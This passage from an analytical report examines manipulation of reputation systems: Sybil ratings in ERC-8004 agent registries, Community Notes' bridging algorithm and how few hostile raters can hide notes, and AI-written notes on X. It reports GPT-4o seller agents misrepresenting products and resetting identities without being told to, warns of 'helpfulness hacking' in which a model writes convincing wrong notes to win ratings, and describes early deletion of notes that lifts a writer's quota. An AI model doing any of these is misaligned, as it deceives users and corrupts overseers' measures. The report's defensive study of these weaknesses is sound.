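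Agents, people and simple scripts can all rate an agent. The reviewer's account sends the registry a number and optional labels for what the number measures, such as "uptime". The reviewer can also link to a file with proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. Reviewers can revoke a rating, though the record stays visible. The registry blocks ratings from the accounts of an agent's owner or operator, but they can easily open another account and use that.

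The registry keeps no overall score. Whoever consults it chooses which reviewers and labels to include, and the software returns the average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with one rating of:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

A single rating can drastically change an agent's average because the registry accepts enormous positive and negative numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent that, but the typical agent would still need only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Leaving a rating costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

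To find Sybil feedback, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original account, then recalculated every agent's average without the flagged reviewers' ratings. The last column covers affected agents that still had a rating afterwards.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents affected | Rated agents left with no rating | Median change in score |
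|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 26.4% | 15.8% | −11.0 |
| BSC | 59.2% | 81.4% | 77.9% | +9.1 |
| Base | 90.6% | 96.2% | 86.8% | +0.2 |

On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had mostly raised scores, especially for agents that offered a service. On BSC, removing the flagged ratings raised the typical remaining score, so not all of them had inflated scores. One group of 20 linked accounts left 21,863 ratings on BSC, about three-quarters of the total, and most were exactly 70. An automated rating service could produce this pattern without any intent to deceive.

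A shared source of money is only indirect evidence of a Sybil attack, because customers of a cryptocurrency exchange might all receive their first money from the same account without knowing one another. The method can also miss an operator who pays for accounts from several sources. The evidence is stronger when the accounts also behave alike. On Base, one operator paid for 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

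Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average rating with a median or similar measure, limiting each funding source's influence, and requiring proof of a real transaction. A few extreme ratings have little effect on a median, but using one wouldn't help much on Base, where 92.6% of ratings came from flagged accounts. Proof of payment would help only if the registry checked it, and even then an operator could pay its own agent and get most of the money back.

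### Do agents exploit reputation rules without being told to?

Xiong and colleagues' data can't show whether an operator ordered the manipulation or an agent thought of it. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues looked for unprompted cheating in a simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026). Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this five times.

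A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could make $4 honestly or $6 by passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and could then leave a good or bad rating. The instructions made profit the sellers' only goal, allowed them to advertise any quality regardless of the truth, and listed re-entering the market with a fresh reputation as an available action, but didn't direct them to cheat.

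Lei and colleagues measured intent by asking every seller five questions per round. Each question had an exploitative and a compliant answer. The questions and answers didn't enter the sellers' memory, so neither could influence later decisions.

| What the question asked about | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|
| Selling low quality in an imagined final round | 100% |
| Taking a new identity to clear many bad reviews | 63% |
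| Selling low quality at the start, before buyers know the seller | 43% |
| Cutting prices to gain reputation quickly | 23% |
| Acting dishonestly while ratings are delayed | 16% |

The wording of the questions limits what the answers show. The question about a new identity included the premise that sellers had many bad reviews for past fraud, whatever their actual record. Lei and colleagues use the 23% figure as a measure of building a reputation on small sales to cheat on large ones. But the question behind it was only about cutting prices, "potentially to leverage it later", and sellers in this market couldn't set prices, so the figure doesn't show that 23% would have cheated on large sales.

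The sellers' actions are better evidence. They took a new identity 10.6 times per run, about once per seller, and 26% of their listings advertised low-quality products as high-quality. In another set of runs with ratings alone, the figure was about 13%. GPT-4o therefore cheated without a direct order, but in a minority of listings.

The market couldn't show whether ratings discourage cheating, because buyers had so much money that every product sold, whatever the seller's rating. A seller who spent the whole budget on cheating could make $54 a round, compared with $16 from honest high-quality sales. Switching to a fresh identity brought no extra sales, but sellers still did it, perhaps because their instructions said a better rating might attract buyers. The results also come from a single model released in 2024.

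Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit. A buyer who received a worse product than advertised could pay $1 to challenge the seller, who then lost $8. A seller earned $6 from an unchallenged false claim and $4 from an honest one, so cheating earned less on average if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Misrepresented products fell from 46 to 14 per run. Deposits work when someone can check the claim afterwards, as with a product's quality, but would be harder to use for opinions on a forum.

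### What carries over to communities of people

The weakness in ERC-8004's ratings would also affect a site for people if it averaged ratings from cheap accounts, because a person with a script could open the same accounts and leave the same ratings.

Moltbook's missing votes are a better guide to automated participants in human communities than to people, who vote without a checklist. Automated participants' voting may depend heavily on their operator's instructions, and an operator can change what thousands of accounts do on the same day by editing one file. People rarely all change their habits at once, so moderators could look for such sudden shifts.

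A good record is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a person, since an operator can replace the model behind an account while keeping its karma. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a partial remedy for groups of agents that debate a question and combine their answers. The system considers the quality of each agent's current answer as well as its record, and limits the combined influence of agents running on the same model. On maths problems where some agents were trying to mislead the group, it was right 62% of the time, against 54% for the best alternative. Limiting the influence of each model requires knowing which model each agent runs on, and a forum for people usually doesn't even know which of its members are software.

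## Community Notes: how many bad raters the rating algorithm can bear

A batch of low-effort ratings can move any average in the ERC-8004 registries. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, makes this harder by giving credit for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, usually with links to sources. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X shows a note publicly only if it reaches helpful status. Meta, TikTok and Google have launched similar systems.

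*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors must have been on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. At first they can only rate notes. They gain points when a rating matches the note's final status, lose points when it doesn't, and can write notes once they have five points. These requirements are another form of dues for newcomers, and the points reward people for predicting a note's final status, whether or not that status is right.

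Community Notes launched as Birdwatch in January 2021 and at first showed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. Contributors tended to rate along party lines, so the company switched to a bridging algorithm. It also publishes the code and the ratings. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers said that with everything open, you can't "naively add up" votes.

Most notes never appear. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues report in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% were rated not helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Someone can therefore keep a note hidden by preventing agreement among raters, without getting it rated not helpful.

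### How the algorithm separates helpfulness from viewpoint

The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then models the rating r that rater u gives note n as a sum:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- **μ** is the overall leniency of all raters.
- **i_u** is how much more lenient this rater is than the average.
- **i_n** is the note's helpfulness, the number the system wants to know.
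- **f_u·f_n** is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software calculates all these numbers together so that the sums come as close as possible to the actual ratings. Two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. The scale usually corresponds to political orientation, although the software receives no information about anyone's politics.

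The fitting also penalises every value that differs from zero (regularisation), which stops a few ratings from producing extreme estimates. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives X's penalty weight as 0.15 for the i terms and 0.03 for the f terms. When helpfulness and viewpoint could both explain a note's approval, the fit therefore tends to favour viewpoint, which carries the smaller penalty.

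Under the basic rule, X shows a note if it is helpful enough (i_n above 0.4) and not too one-sided (f_n between −0.5 and 0.5).

To see why agreement across viewpoints raises i_n, suppose μ + i_u is 0.5 for every rater. Subtracting it leaves an adjusted rating of +0.5 for "helpful" and −0.5 for "not helpful". If the raters' own numbers stay fixed, finding i_n and f_n is like plotting the adjusted ratings against the raters' viewpoints and fitting a straight line to them. The line's height at the neutral point is i_n and its slope is f_n. The table uses twenty raters with viewpoints of +0.5 or −0.5, and illustrative penalty weights of 2 on i_n and 0.4 on f_n, the same five-to-one ratio that X uses.

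| Ratings | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful, 10 from each side | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |
| 20 helpful, all from one side | 0.21 | 0.53 | No |
| 10 helpful from one side, 10 not helpful from the other | 0 | 0.93 | No |

Raters approved both of the first two notes unanimously. The second gets less than half as much credit for being helpful because its raters' shared viewpoint could explain their approval.

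### What a few hostile ratings do

When the two sides balance, as in the table's first row, the calculation is simple:

i_n = (sum of adjusted ratings) / (number of ratings + 2)

Twenty ratings of +0.5 give a score of 10/22, or 0.45, so X shows the note. If three hostile raters with no known viewpoint then mark it "not helpful", the sum falls to 8.5 and the divisor rises to 25. The score drops to 0.34 and X stops showing the note, though two such raters would have been enough to hide it.

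The three hostile raters look neutral if they are new. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain that the penalty holds a new rater's viewpoint near zero until there are enough ratings to estimate it. This keeps the model stable, but a rater near zero looks like an impartial judge whose opinion should count. If the model had already placed the three far to one side, with f_u at 1, it would have attributed part of their hostility to viewpoint, and i_n would have been 0.38. The note would still have been hidden, but by a smaller margin.

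How many hostile raters a note can withstand depends heavily on how lenient raters usually are. In the example, even unanimous approval barely gets the note past the threshold. Selvam and colleagues put μ and the average i_u each at about 0.17 on X, so a "helpful" rating there is worth 0.66 after adjustment and a "not helpful" one −0.34. With those values and the same penalty, hiding the note would take six hostile raters against twenty honest ones.

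### Simulating bad raters

X's data can't be used to measure how often the algorithm is wrong, because there is no agreed list of which notes are truly helpful. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known helpfulness, leniency and viewpoints. They linked them with 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as on X, and ran X's published code on these data.

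Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in the main comparisons, although the paper's discussion gives 30–40% for the most favourable conditions. When honest raters varied a lot in leniency, it failed to publish more than 80%.

The main cause is probably too few ratings. In a separate test with 2,000 notes and 2,000 raters, where every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of helpful notes. In the main simulation, the average note had 92 ratings and some had as few as five. By the formula above, five unanimous "helpful" ratings give 2.5/7, or 0.36, so such a note stays hidden until more people rate it.

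Most of these mistakes involved borderline notes. Without bad raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rate poor notes honestly but mark down notes that deserve to be shown. These raters didn't coordinate with one another. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the system published only unhelpful notes. When the bad raters marked down good notes only about 70% of the time, the same thing happened once they made up more than 20% of raters.

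A second kind of bad rater marks down helpful notes only if they come from one side. When these raters made up about 5% of all raters, the targeted side started losing more of its helpful notes than the other side. At about 20%, it lost all of them, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. The share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, and was lowest when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

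The targeted attack cut the share of the targeted side's notes that got published from around 20% to around 1%. X could look for such a drop, but it would need a reliable way to tell which side a note belongs to. Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm's own estimates of viewpoint became much less accurate under attack.

### Why the filter on unreliable raters fails

The algorithm is supposed to remove bad raters before they do this much damage. *Community Notes by X* explains that it estimates everything twice. After the first round, it compares each person's ratings with the verdicts, drops people whose ratings predicted the verdicts poorly, and calculates the final results from the remaining ratings. In the version that Truong and colleagues tested, at least two-thirds of a person's ratings had to match the verdicts.

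Unlike Slashdot's meta-moderators, this filter can judge raters only against the first round's verdicts, which the bad raters helped produce. Suppose a bad rater rates 100 notes, 40 of which deserve to be shown. If the first round gets every verdict right, the rater matches the other 60 and the filter removes the account. If hostile ratings have reversed seven of the 40 verdicts, the rater matches 67 and the filter keeps the account. The ratings of every account the filter keeps also count in the final round.

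In the simulations, the filter removed nearly all the bad raters when they were few, but almost none once they passed the critical share. It also removed honest raters. When the bad raters targeted one side, most of the accounts it removed were honest, even while it was still catching many of the bad ones. Truong and colleagues got about the same error rates with the filter switched off.

### What the simulation leaves out

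The simulation in *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation* covers only the core of the algorithm. According to the study's code repository, the simulated notes have no text, so the parts of X's system that sort notes by topic couldn't run. The simulated raters also don't give reasons for their ratings, such as spam or harassment, which X uses in separate checks.

Every simulated rating arrives a millisecond after the note, so the simulation doesn't capture how ratings develop over time. On X, a note that goes public attracts more ratings, which can lead to a bad note being taken down again, but a good note that hostile raters hide early doesn't get those extra ratings.

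The simulated bad raters also know each note's true helpfulness, which real ones would have to guess. The 12% figure comes from one simulated dataset per combination of settings, whereas the results on targeted suppression are averages over 100.

For these reasons, 12% is better read as a warning about the core algorithm than as the breaking point of X's whole system. To reach 12%, an attacker would also have to add about 157,000 accounts, because nearly 1.2 million people had already rated notes by June 2025. That is fewer than the 575,000 dormant accounts Meta found in Pakistan, but each of the attacker's accounts would need six months on X and its own phone number.

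An attack on a single note takes far fewer bad raters, because contributors choose what to rate. If a note has 92 honest ratings, 13 hostile ones would make up 12% of the total. The attacker's share of the ratings matters more than its share of the accounts, as with Slashdot's meta-moderation.

### Weighting raters by their record

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to people whose ratings follow the quality of notes. They add one number to the model for each rater, ρ_u:

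r = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n

If ρ_u is 1, the rater counts as much as in the present system. If it is near 0, the rater's scores have little to do with how good a note is, once leniency and viewpoint are taken out, and the algorithm largely ignores them. For a note with balanced support, the estimate becomes:

i_n = (sum of ρ_u × adjusted rating) / (sum of ρ_u² + 2)

In the earlier example, suppose the twenty honest raters have a ρ of 1 and the three hostile ones have 0.5 because of their past behaviour. The result is 9.25/22.75, or 0.41, and the note stays up.

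Goyal and colleagues found that trusting the raters whose scores the model predicts best would reward partisans who always vote for one side, because they are the most predictable. The ρ that Goyal and colleagues use does not count agreement that viewpoint already explains.

The test of the method used 45 million real ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The trait appears to be real. Measurements from two random halves of each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. So the system can recognise a careful rater fairly reliably, but only after many ratings.

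On notes that eventually drew at least 200 ratings, the new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as the current one. With it, good notes would appear sooner and there would be less suppression caused by too few ratings. But the comparison measures each method against its own later estimate, so a method that quickly settled on a wrong answer would also do well. Goyal and colleagues checked for this using artificial data with known answers. With 30% bad raters, the new method's squared error was about a quarter lower.

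#### How it holds up under attack

In one test, Goyal and colleagues replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 of the 173,000 most active raters. A third of these corrupted raters voted purely by viewpoint, a third voted at random, and a third always voted "helpful". An honest rater picked at random still had a higher ρ than a corrupted one about 96% of the time. This is impressive, since most of the active raters were corrupted in the largest attack. However, none of them behaved like Truong and colleagues' bad raters, who rate poor notes honestly but vote against good ones.

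A second test, closer to a real suppression campaign, used 100 groups of 10 to 80 partisan raters. Each group marked down good notes from the other side. The new method reduced the average squared shift in the targeted notes' scores by 8–39%, which means the typical shift was only about 4–22% smaller. Goyal and colleagues don't report how many notes would have changed status.

The protection was weakest against the smallest groups, probably because of how the test worked. Every attacker already had at least 50 real ratings, and each member of a group of ten added only about ten hostile ones, too few to damage a good record much.

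Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an account could exploit the same weakness deliberately, by rating many notes honestly to build influence and then using it against a few targets. Suppose an account rates 95 notes honestly and marks down five that deserve to be shown. If all 100 notes are equally good, its ρ is about (95 − 5)/100, or 0.9. Three such accounts would reduce the note in the example to 0.35 and hide it, because the weighting barely discounts ratings from accounts with such good records.

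A language model can supply the honest ratings if it judges notes about as well as a careful contributor does, and the people who benefit from those ratings have no reason to complain. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving recent behaviour more weight, so that an account couldn't rely on its old record for long. They start newcomers at a ρ of 1, which gives a new account full influence until its ratings lower that value. They could instead start newcomers at 0 and make them earn their influence, but good notes would then take longer to appear.

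A large enough group could also change the quality estimates that ρ depends on, which is the same circularity that defeats X's filter.

### Coordinated rating on X

The best-documented real case involved only five accounts. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes how they worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others tied to the Conservative Party. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote their own notes, sometimes with identical wording, arguing that no correction was needed. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

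Notes on 84 posts lost their public status at a higher rate than usual. That fits the arithmetic for a small group that concentrates its ratings on a few notes, but it doesn't prove that the five accounts caused the losses, since notes on politicians' posts during an election attract plenty of hostile ratings from sincere users. Some of the group's attempts failed, and some of its objections were correct. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and it reported no sign that software cast the ratings.

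Raters can cause similar problems without coordinating or being dishonest. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) attributes some of the instability in notes' status to a small group of very active raters.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a group could get a poor note shown. In simulations using X's historical data, they found that coordinated accounts could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the helpfulness threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. They tested only the core algorithm. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X.

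They estimate that nearly all of the cost of such an attack is for maintaining accounts with verified phone numbers. Submitting the ratings costs very little, even when people do it by hand. None of the Community Notes systems has a public API for submitting ratings, so an automated rater would have to use the site the way a person does, which AI agents can do.

### X's safeguards

X has added several checks on top of the core algorithm, which Selvam and colleagues describe:

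- **Correlated ratings:** the system looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often. It can discard their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them.
- **Very active raters:** it recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score falls too low, the note has to gather more ratings.
- **Support from both sides:** a note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
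- **Sampled raters:** X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and calculates a second score from their ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note isn't shown.

The first check works best against accounts that an operator uses repeatedly, because each note the accounts rate together makes the pattern clearer. Accounts used for only one or two targets leave much less of a pattern.

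Another defense is to sample the contributors who rate each note, so that raters can't choose their targets. If X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, an operator would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample. X introduced this check as a result of the study. It makes running large numbers of accounts expensive again without asking anything more of honest contributors.

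But these checks mostly guard against showing bad notes, and the last three can only hold a note back. A high score from the sampled raters won't restore a good note that hostile raters have pushed below the threshold, at least as Selvam and colleagues describe the rule. Discarding correlated ratings could restore it in principle. However, in the announcement quoted by Social Media Today, X promises only to stop such ratings from "contributing to notes achieving helpful status", and the five accounts in the UK were trying to do the reverse.

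## Community Notes: AI writers judged by human raters

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, but only people may rate the notes. X labels the AI notes on the rating form, so nobody has to work out which accounts are automated. By mid-2026 these systems were writing about half of the notes the public saw, which makes this the largest working case of a crowd overseeing AI contributors.

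X announced the programme on 1 July 2025 as "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). The fullest account of how it works is *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026). All six work on Community Notes for X, so their favourable reading of the results needs checking against outside work.

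### Admission and quotas

An applicant needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and doesn't already contribute to Community Notes. The applicant's software fetches posts that X users have questioned and submits trial notes. X then applies three checks to the latest 50:

- **Working links:** at least 95% of the notes must have links that open.
- **Abuse:** a classifier must clear at least 98% of the notes of harassment and abuse.
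- **Predicted approval:** a small language model called ClaimOpinion, trained on raters' past decisions, scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that reached helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these checks shows whether a note is true or whether its link supports it. On Wikipedia, most of the AI-written articles that Wiki Education examined cited real sources that didn't contain the claims, and links like those would pass the checks. The checks also turn away few applicants. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the process, 52 submitted at least 50 notes, and only 5 of those failed.

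The tighter control comes afterwards, through a daily quota based on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (H − N) / (H + N + U)

H is the number of an AI writer's recent notes with helpful status, N is the number rated not helpful, and U is the number still undecided. X uses either the last 100 notes or the last 14 days, whichever gives the higher rate. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that covering posts few people see doesn't lower a writer's rate.

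| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

New writers can submit up to 10 notes a day. The limit drops to 2 if raters found 8 of a writer's last 10 decided notes unhelpful, and it can't exceed five times the writer's recent daily average.

This record expires quickly, so an operator who replaces a good model with a worse one will soon lose most of the quota. A Stack Overflow member, by contrast, keeps moderation tools earned years ago. However, the quota applies to each account, and one operator can run several. X's own system, the Community Writer, uses six. In four weeks of June 2026, these accounts submitted notes on about 40,000 posts, or 1,430 a day, nearly three times the maximum for one account.

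### From 7% to half

Published figures for AI's share of Community Notes differ widely, mainly because they count different things. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the US think tank R Street Institute, counted every note written over seven months, starting when AI writers had barely begun. Indicator counted only notes the public could see in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues measured only the Community Writer in June, and *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) did the same for September.

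| Period | Whose notes | Share of notes written | Share of helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI writers | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| February 2026 | All AI writers | 10.5% | About 20% (estimate) |
| Early to mid-May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | – | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | Community Writer | 41% | 52% |
| September 2026 | Community Writer | – | 55% |

The February estimate assumes that human notes reached helpful status at their average rate for the seven months. AI's share of helpful notes is larger than its share of notes written because AI notes reached that status more often. Totals that go back to September 2025 also understate AI's current share. According to the tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, AI writers had produced 11,876 helpful notes by mid-May, about a fifth of the nearly 61,000 published since they joined, but by then they were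 producing more than half of the new ones.

AI writers' share of the notes written still grew very fast, from a tenth in February to at least 41% in June.

In May, Indicator described the leading accounts as anonymous and the people behind them as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In the autumn, X published the Community Writer's code and a list of its accounts, which showed that X itself had been running most of them. In September its six accounts wrote over 90% of all AI notes. DiResta points out that Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the platform, and that X has now regained much of that power.

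Miller and colleagues reply, in effect, that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and faces the same checks and quotas as everyone else. But outsiders have to pay to use X's model, Grok, or to search X's posts, which notes often cite as sources. X can also afford to generate many drafts and discard most of them. In June, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts to get some 3,600 helpful notes.

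### Comparing AI and human notes

In Purnell's comparison, 18.0% of 31,464 AI notes reached helpful status, against 8.9% of 392,451 other notes. But the two groups covered different posts. AI writers choose from posts that other users have questioned, and their software can skip unpromising ones, while people can write about any post.

Some 17.6% of the human notes also defended a post as not misleading, which no AI note did. Even if none of those reached helpful status, leaving them out would raise the human rate only to 10.9%, so they explain little of the gap. Purnell's "human" group can also include bots, because it covers every account that didn't enrol as an AI writer. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one bot outside the official programme that wrote more than 50,000 notes in a year to warn users about deceptive sites.

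Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a better comparison by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to research each post and GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and, if so, to draft it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. The analysis uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

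In the raw results, 13% of the AI writer's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. But the AI writer's notes usually came later, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. The median AI note received 22 ratings, and the median human note received 51. X's scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a later note is at a disadvantage regardless of its quality.

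Li and Bakker tried to remove this disadvantage in two ways. They first compared individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and left-leaning raters did nearly the same. Right-leaning raters scored the AI notes only about 0.01 higher. A note needs support from both sides to appear, so a preference concentrated among neutral and left-leaning raters helps the AI notes less than the average suggests.

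The researchers then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. With these scores, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have reached helpful status, a difference that could be due to chance. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings matched 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

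This is good evidence that raters found one carefully built AI writer at least as acceptable as the people writing about the same posts, and perhaps slightly more acceptable. However, CJR reported in November 2025 that raters found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, with large differences between bots. DiResta calculates that about 9% of the Community Writer's notes reach helpful status if deleted notes count as failures. That rate is similar to those of other leading bots and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

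AI's lead in helpful notes comes largely from volume. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the leading AI account wrote 1,143 notes in about eleven weeks, of which 174 (15%) were rated helpful. The person with the most helpful notes had 105 out of 443 (24%).

Raters consistently faulted AI notes for being unnecessary. On posts where Li and Bakker could compare AI and human notes, raters gave this reason in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Their AI writer sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims. Purnell describes a note that correctly placed a public figure at a conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location.

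### Does approval mean that a note is true?

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argued for letting AI write notes and humans rate them. They also warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model rewarded for high ratings could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. These notes will pass if raters can't tell the difference.

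X designed almost every stage of the Community Writer to win raters' approval. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained on what raters previously found helpful. Each model drafts up to three notes for a post, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one from each model. Another model then rejects drafts that seem unlikely to reach helpful status. The University of Zurich's software on r/changemyview chose its comments in a similar way.

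The system also examines evidence. Its writing models search the web and can decline to write a note when they find no good source. A separate check compares images in the post with images on the cited page, and rejects a claim that a picture is old unless the source contains the same picture. These checks should catch many errors, but Miller and colleagues report how often notes win approval, not how often they are correct.

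In Li and Bakker's test, raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, in 24.0% and 22.6% of critical ratings. AI notes also cited somewhat more reliable sites, according to published ratings of news sources. Neither result independently checks accuracy, because the first comes from the same raters whose judgment is in question, and a reliable site may not support the claim it is cited for.

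Miller and colleagues cite an outside check that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The check was published in 2024, before X allowed AI writers, and covered a subject with many authoritative sources. The result is encouraging about the raters, but it can't show how they judge notes that a model has optimised for their approval.

The outside evidence on AI notes consists mostly of individual cases. CJR found numerous notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context. It describes two errors about Donald Trump, including a note that treated his presidency as having ended in 2021, and raters kept both from appearing. Raters also never approved a note claiming that an MSNBC video of an October 2025 protest was from 2017, a claim NewsGuard and the BBC found to be false. But contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz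 relied on it when he posted the false claim, and he later deleted his post.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of an AI writer's submitted notes are wrong, and raters approve 10% of the accurate notes and 2% of the wrong ones. About 1% of its visible notes would then be wrong. If the writer learns to make its errors more convincing and raters approve 5% of the wrong notes, that share would rise to about 2.6%. Among 3,600 visible notes a month, that is roughly 90 wrong notes instead of 40. The writer's approval rate would rise only from 9.6% to 9.75%, so neither the quota nor X's published statistics would reveal the problem. To detect it, fact-checkers would have to examine a random sample of approved notes.

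Raters can also withhold approval from true notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers responded quickly, and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. DiResta runs an AI writer, so she has an interest in the outcome, but a larger check by NewsGuard had a similar result. It found no visible note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure measures coverage, not the accuracy of the notes that did appear.

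### The raters' time

A note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach helpful status. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement, so extra raters alone wouldn't clear the backlog.

Purnell is more optimistic about what extra ratings could achieve. He identified 7,040 AI notes that lacked ratings and projected that 6,193 of them would become visible if people rated them. The projection assumes they would succeed at the same 88.8% rate as AI notes that received a verdict. But that rate excludes about 15,500 AI notes that, by his count, X's algorithm blocked because their support came too heavily from one side. If those count as failures, the success rate falls to 26% and the projection to about 1,800.

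AI writers increase the number of notes that need ratings. The Community Writer submitted about 40,000 notes in June, 41% of the total, which implies nearly 98,000 new notes in four weeks, compared with about 60,000 in all of September 2025. If the total number of ratings had stayed the same, the average note would have received roughly 40% fewer.

So far the backlog hasn't obviously grown. About 88% of notes are undecided, a share DiResta describes as fairly stable for three years. AI writers also need fewer ratings to produce a helpful note. Purnell counted 304 ratings for every AI note that reached helpful status and 908 for every human one. In June the Community Writer received 22% of ratings and produced 52% of helpful notes. This is partly because X's software predicts which posts could earn a helpful note before any are written. On the largest list of candidate posts, it passes only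 17% to the writing models. This filtering reduces raters' work, but it also makes the system less likely to address misleading posts on which raters are unlikely to agree.

The other saving comes from deleting notes early. The Community Writer checks each note's ratings every minute and predicts the outcome from how many people with left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning rating histories approve. Its normal rule allows deletion after five ratings, but it can delete a note after three or four if the prediction is confident enough.

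Early deletion also protects the writer's daily quota. Suppose 20 of an account's last 100 notes are rated helpful, 10 are rated not helpful and 70 are undecided. Its hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If it had deleted the 10 unhelpful notes before they were given that rating, they would still count in the total but would not be subtracted from the helpful notes. The hit rate would be 20% and the quota 500 notes a day. Only writers with at least 100 more helpful than unhelpful notes in the past 90 days can see live ratings, so newcomers can't use this method.

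Relying on so few ratings is risky because three or four hostile raters might get a good note deleted before anyone else sees it, particularly if they are new and the system treats them as neutral. Nobody has reported such an attack, and the model's estimates may often be too uncertain to trigger a deletion, but people who want to suppress notes have a reason to rate them early.

X has also tried giving contributors a smaller task than writing notes. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts at the request of experienced writers and revises in response to suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Suggestions that corrected facts or added context were the most likely to change the text, and the notes generally improved with revision. Yet they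 reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. Experienced contributors, who were already busy, did most of the work.

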